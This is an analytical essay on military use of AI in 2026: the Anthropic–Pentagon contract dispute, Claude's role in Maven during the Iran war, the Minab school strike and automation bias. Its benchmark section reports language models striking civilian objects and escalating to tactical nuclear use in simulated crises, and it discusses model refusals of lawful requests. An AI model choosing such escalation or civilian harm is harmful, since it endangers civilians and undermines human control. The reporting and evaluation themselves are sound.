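| "The department will follow the surveillance laws in force on the date of signing." | Nothing at first | The old limits continue to apply to this model |
| "The department will not use the model to compile profiles of Americans who are not under investigation." | A ban on some uses that may be lawful | The ban stays |

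Only the last clause resembles what Anthropic wanted. The second promises only that the government will obey the law, though it may look like a safeguard in a press release. A promise to follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons adds just as little, since the department can rewrite the directive.

An agency's lawyers are the first to interpret the clause, and they often decide in secret whether a planned use is lawful. The company could object only if it learned about the use. Even the fourth clause would do little on an isolated network unless an inspector could read the logs and tell the company about a breach. Inspection could therefore make a modest clause protect people better than a strict one that nobody checks.

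An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't necessarily require a developer to remove its model's refusal training, so the model may still refuse requests that the government is permitted to make. A careful contract would specify whether the developer must fix such refusals and how quickly, since a commander who has paid for all lawful uses will expect them to work.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's position rests on command authority. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike Amodei, a president can be voted out of office. If each supplier could add its own bans, a commander with ten suppliers might have to follow ten sets of company rules, each with its own definition of an autonomous weapon.

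Dependence on one supplier makes this worse. Whoever was at fault, the argument over the Maduro operation showed that the two sides could read the same terms differently at a dangerous time. This is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy another model, but a much weaker reason to stop other agencies and private companies from dealing with Anthropic, since their use of Claude could not make a weapon fail.

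#### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons rests mainly on a claim about reliability. Harris and Cho quote the company's statement that using current models in such weapons "would endanger America's warfighters and civilians". A developer is well placed to judge this, but the Pentagon could respond with its own test results. Its directive already requires realistic tests, so the two sides might have agreed to let the ban lapse for any system that passed a specified test.

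They don't seem to have tried this, and Anthropic's other arguments may have made it harder. The company also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that a customer can't satisfy with better data. The ban could also be too broad. If it covered a system that shoots down incoming missiles, a task for which a human crew may be too slow, keeping the model out might lead to deaths.

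The ban on mass surveillance rests more on a gap in the law. An agency might lawfully hold or buy many separate records about a person, and until recently the labour of combining them limited what it could do. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to turn those records into a profile. Profiling a million people would take 250 analysts a full year:

1,000,000 people × 0.5 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 250 years of work

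Few agencies could spare so many people, and some of the 250 might object or talk to a journalist. With a model, a handful of staff could do the same work without any change in the law. Anthropic is right that "lawful" is a poor limit on an activity legislators never thought possible. But this is a judgement about privacy and government, on which an AI company has no more authority than anyone else. Its technical knowledge helps show that the law has a gap, and voters and their representatives should decide how to close it.

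#### Limits set by Congress

This leads to the view that Congress should set the limits. A supplier's ban applies only to its own model, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted the department's terms. A statute would apply to every model the department uses, including open-weight ones whose developers have no contract with it. It would also address the Pentagon's best objection, that a private company should not restrict the armed forces, because an elected body would set the restrictions.

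Congress legislates slowly and can easily leave the hardest military questions for others to settle, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A law on mass surveillance would have to define it, perhaps by the number of people profiled without individual suspicion. Agencies could get around too narrow a definition by splitting one large search into many small ones, while too broad a definition might stop an agency from searching travel records for one suspect. The best argument for letting companies keep some limits until Congress acts is that a developer's refusal may be the only limit on a use that the law doesn't yet address.

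Congress can revisit such questions in the defence authorisation bill it passes almost every year. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. *The Vanguard USA* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Supplier reports would help the department learn about faults in other customers' work, but they would not tell a developer when its model had failed on a classified network. A law requiring the department and its suppliers to report to each other would be more useful, and neither side would have to give up its position on who controls the model.

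## AI in combat and the evidence on its reliability, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US Central Command (Centcom) used Claude in the American campaign, which it ran. The model was one of several AI tools in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for targeting and command. The system grew out of the drone-video project that Google left in 2018.

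### Maven in the war on Iran

Maven combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture for commanders. American officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that much of that work took several minutes with Maven, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

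Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times story, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Bloomberg also uses that phrase, so the second version has somewhat better support. A point of interest should still need much human analysis before an attack, but it differs little from a target if officers have no time for that analysis.

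American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

Officers had more time than this for each target, because many people worked in parallel and planning began before the war. But the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for final checks. By April 6, the total had reached 13,000 targets.

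In March Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the AI tools let leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July, with the war still under way, he had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Faster targeting is clearly useful militarily against a missile launcher about to fire, but much less so against a building that has stood in the same place for years.

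### The strike on the school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Bloomberg's sources described two Tomahawk missiles, while Just Security counted three strikes on the compound. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to an interior prayer room, and the second strike hit that room.

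The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but it is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks. According to news reports, a preliminary military review had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website. The American military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

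#### What officials told the press

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described a series of smaller failures. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the database that supplied data for targeting. Maven received the old classification and listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they did. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often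 comes to differ from the contract.

Palantir's reply is reasonable about the database, since the company did not label the school a naval base. But Palantir also has employees inside Centcom's headquarters who keep the software running, so it had a better chance than most suppliers to notice that officers expected a check the product did not perform. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show whether anyone had asked for one before the war. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely request such features and therefore don't get them.

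The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Hegseth reduced its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. That team did not review the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they normally included checking which civilians were nearby. Officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, but someone whose job was to look for civilians would have seen the file, and the school was easy to find online.

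#### Whether AI caused the mistake

Some early accounts of the Minab school strike in Iran largely cleared AI of blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. Armed forces have also made terrible mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

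These accounts are compatible with the later ones about over-reliance. People created the wrong label years before the war and failed to correct it. Maven then let people turn old labels into a target list much faster than before, and some trusted it to find errors it did not check for. Lewis said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military work "can speed up that type of error".

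All of this depends on accounts from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to spread the blame. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, and Cooper told lawmakers on May 19 that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official told KEYT that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the November 3 elections. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

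In September, United Nations investigators reported that they had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That finding concerns the state's duty to verify targets and doesn't depend on which software it used.

### What Anthropic could not find out

In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude or any other AI had played, because Anthropic had no access to that information (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed.

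Amodei could fairly say that Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for targeting if a person approved each strike. But he could not know whether that person had examined the evidence or only clicked through a list.

To learn anything useful from the strike, Anthropic would need to know whether Claude handled the Minab file, what the file contained, what Claude wrote about it, and what the officers did next. If the file included a doubt about the site and Claude left it out of a summary, that would be a fault in the model, and it might recur when a hospital or an insurance company uses it. If Claude never saw the file, Anthropic has nothing to fix. Anthropic can't tell from outside which of these happened. Palantir could learn from the strike and change its product because its staff work with the users, whereas Anthropic, whose model is inside that product, learned about the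 strike from the news.

Sending the developer a report after each serious incident, with secret details removed, would let it correct such faults. The developer would also find it harder to plead ignorance if it later relied on the contractor defence.

### Who is exposed when the system is wrong

Civilians suffer most from these failures and are not party to any of the contracts. But a wrong answer can also endanger the force that relies on it, as when Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

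In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises a CNN investigation, the chatbot combined public sources with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the mistake. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

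The second use of AI may have been more dangerous than the first, because an officer reading a chatbot's answer on a screen has some reason to doubt it, but the same answer in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources.

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and stop looking for evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a monitoring task in a simulated cockpit. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong.

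If the press accounts are right, the two incidents of 2026 match those two errors. At Minab, Maven did not flag an old file, so nobody looked further. With the Chinese ship, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people began to act on it. A laboratory task is very different from a war, but soldiers have less time than the volunteers did and a stronger reason to defer to a system their commanders praise.

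Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated intelligence and that a person must approve every strike. Reviewers who check every file themselves might find 90 per cent of the bad targets, leaving two. If the same reviewers assume that the software has already checked for old data, they might find only 30 per cent, leaving 14, even though the software is no worse.

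A tool that shows the date of each photograph and requires a new one before an attack could make reviewers more careful, so removing the software isn't necessarily the remedy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, worries about how officers will use the time AI saves them. He expects some to use it to make more decisions rather than better ones.

#### The operator as a crumple zone

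The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the loss of the F/A-18 is a good example if Hawley was right that the Army had trained crews to act that way.

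It is too early to say whether anyone will play this part for Minab, since the Pentagon has not publicly named anyone responsible. But someone could, because the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic can all cite the assurance that a human makes the final decision. That assurance puts responsibility on a targeting officer or commander who may have had minutes to look at a file. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information and no comparison of old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

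This doesn't excuse everyone who approved the strike. A commander can ask for a new photograph or refuse to attack a target that nobody has checked recently. It is fair to blame a person who had the time, information and authority to stop an attack but did not. If the organisation withheld any of these, most of the blame belongs to the officials who designed the process.

#### Supplier staff

Palantir's employees at Centcom work in Tampa, Florida, where they are in little physical danger from Iran. Staff doing the same job at a base in the Gulf would be within range of Iranian missiles. They might also lose some legal protection, because the law of war allows an enemy to attack civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. Repairing an office network would not normally count as direct participation, but adjusting the software that picks the next target might. A company should settle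 this question with the armed force before sending anyone there.

### Tests of language models on military decisions

Published tests can't show how Maven performed in Iran, but they give some idea of how language models handle military questions. Three recent studies examined the models' knowledge of the rules, choice of targets and behaviour in a nuclear crisis.

#### Knowledge of the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions based on clauses from the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, its ethics regulation and a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, and people checked them. One question asks what limits apply to an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and the attacker must take feasible precautions.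 One of the wrong answers is that such civilians have no protection under any circumstances.

Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing among three options would give about 33 per cent. Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the most, refusing nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which are ordinary in military orders, seem to have triggered some refusals.

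The high scores are less reassuring than they look. Johns and colleagues removed questions on which their reviewers disagreed, but commanders have to decide ambiguous cases too. They also screened out violent content, which probably reduced refusals. But the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so some might do better in normal use. The researchers say a good score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use. A model could answer all 519 questions correctly and still recommend striking the school in Minab, because the file described it as a naval facility.

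#### Choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 as national decision-makers in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models chose their actions over many turns. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and scored the strikes for simulated civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look safer.

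These models could probably recognize the rule they were breaking, since GPT-4o was one of the two top scorers in *ARMOR 2025*. Recognizing a law and following it during a long crisis seem to be different abilities, and an armed force should test both. But Drinkall's simulations used ordinary versions of the models, with no officer to reject bad suggestions, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. For a buyer, the most useful result is the large gap between models, because the choice of supplier also affects how much civilian harm the system may propose.

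#### A simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have run war games with language models for several years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the danger.

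*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on war games played by GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude and Gemini families. The models chose moves on a scale on which 450 marked the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64 per cent, but never started an all-out war. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game that had a deadline. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and in one scenario it did so by the fourth turn.

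GPT-5.2 also reached 1,000 twice, both times because of an accident in the simulation. These accidents could push a move further up the scale than the player intended, and they raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to the maximum. They make the game more realistic, since crises do get out of hand, but the model did not decide to destroy the world in either game. Its mistake was to choose levels so high that an accident could raise them to the maximum.

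Claude's percentages are consistent with 12 and 9 games out of 14, a small sample. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how often experienced officers would cross the same threshold in the same game. A model may treat a simulation as a game to win, as some human players do. The study is good evidence that a model can recommend nuclear use in a plausible crisis, but weak evidence of how often one would do so while advising a real government.

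#### Old models and missing tests

All three studies used commercial or open-weight models instead of Claude Gov, and they predate the models on sale in December 2026, which may do better or worse. *ARMOR 2025* includes GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which were small even when new. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this research to newer questions such as arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

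None of the three main studies covers what went wrong at Minab either. To test for that, an armed force could plant outdated files among genuine ones, run them through the complete system with real officers and a realistic deadline, and count how many bad targets remain at the end. This would test the database, the software and the people together, as they work in a war.

### Who tests before fielding

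The developer, the armed force or an independent office could run such a test, but each has a different weakness. The developer lacks the secret data and wants to sell the system. The armed force has the data and the officers, but it may be in a hurry. In January Hegseth promised to remove bureaucratic barriers and make AI available to roughly 3 million military and civilian staff. Officials under that order have little reason to welcome a test that could delay the rollout.

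An independent office is the best answer to both problems if it has enough staff. The Pentagon has one, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. If the office examined all of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, each employee would have six or seven, in addition to the ships, aircraft and missiles it already covers. It could still concentrate on the few systems that influence attacks, starting with Maven.

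Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive on autonomous weapons, but a buyer can still write the tests into the contract and refuse to field the system until an independent tester has seen the results. A short test is better than none, especially if it checks that the software warns users about old intelligence, an expectation that seems to have failed at Minab.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six AI companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Palantir. It is unclear whether the commitments formally cover military uses, and the auditors may be of little help with those. An auditor whom Anthropic hires could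 examine how the company trains and tests Claude before delivery, but could not examine the model once it is on a classified network that Anthropic itself can't see.
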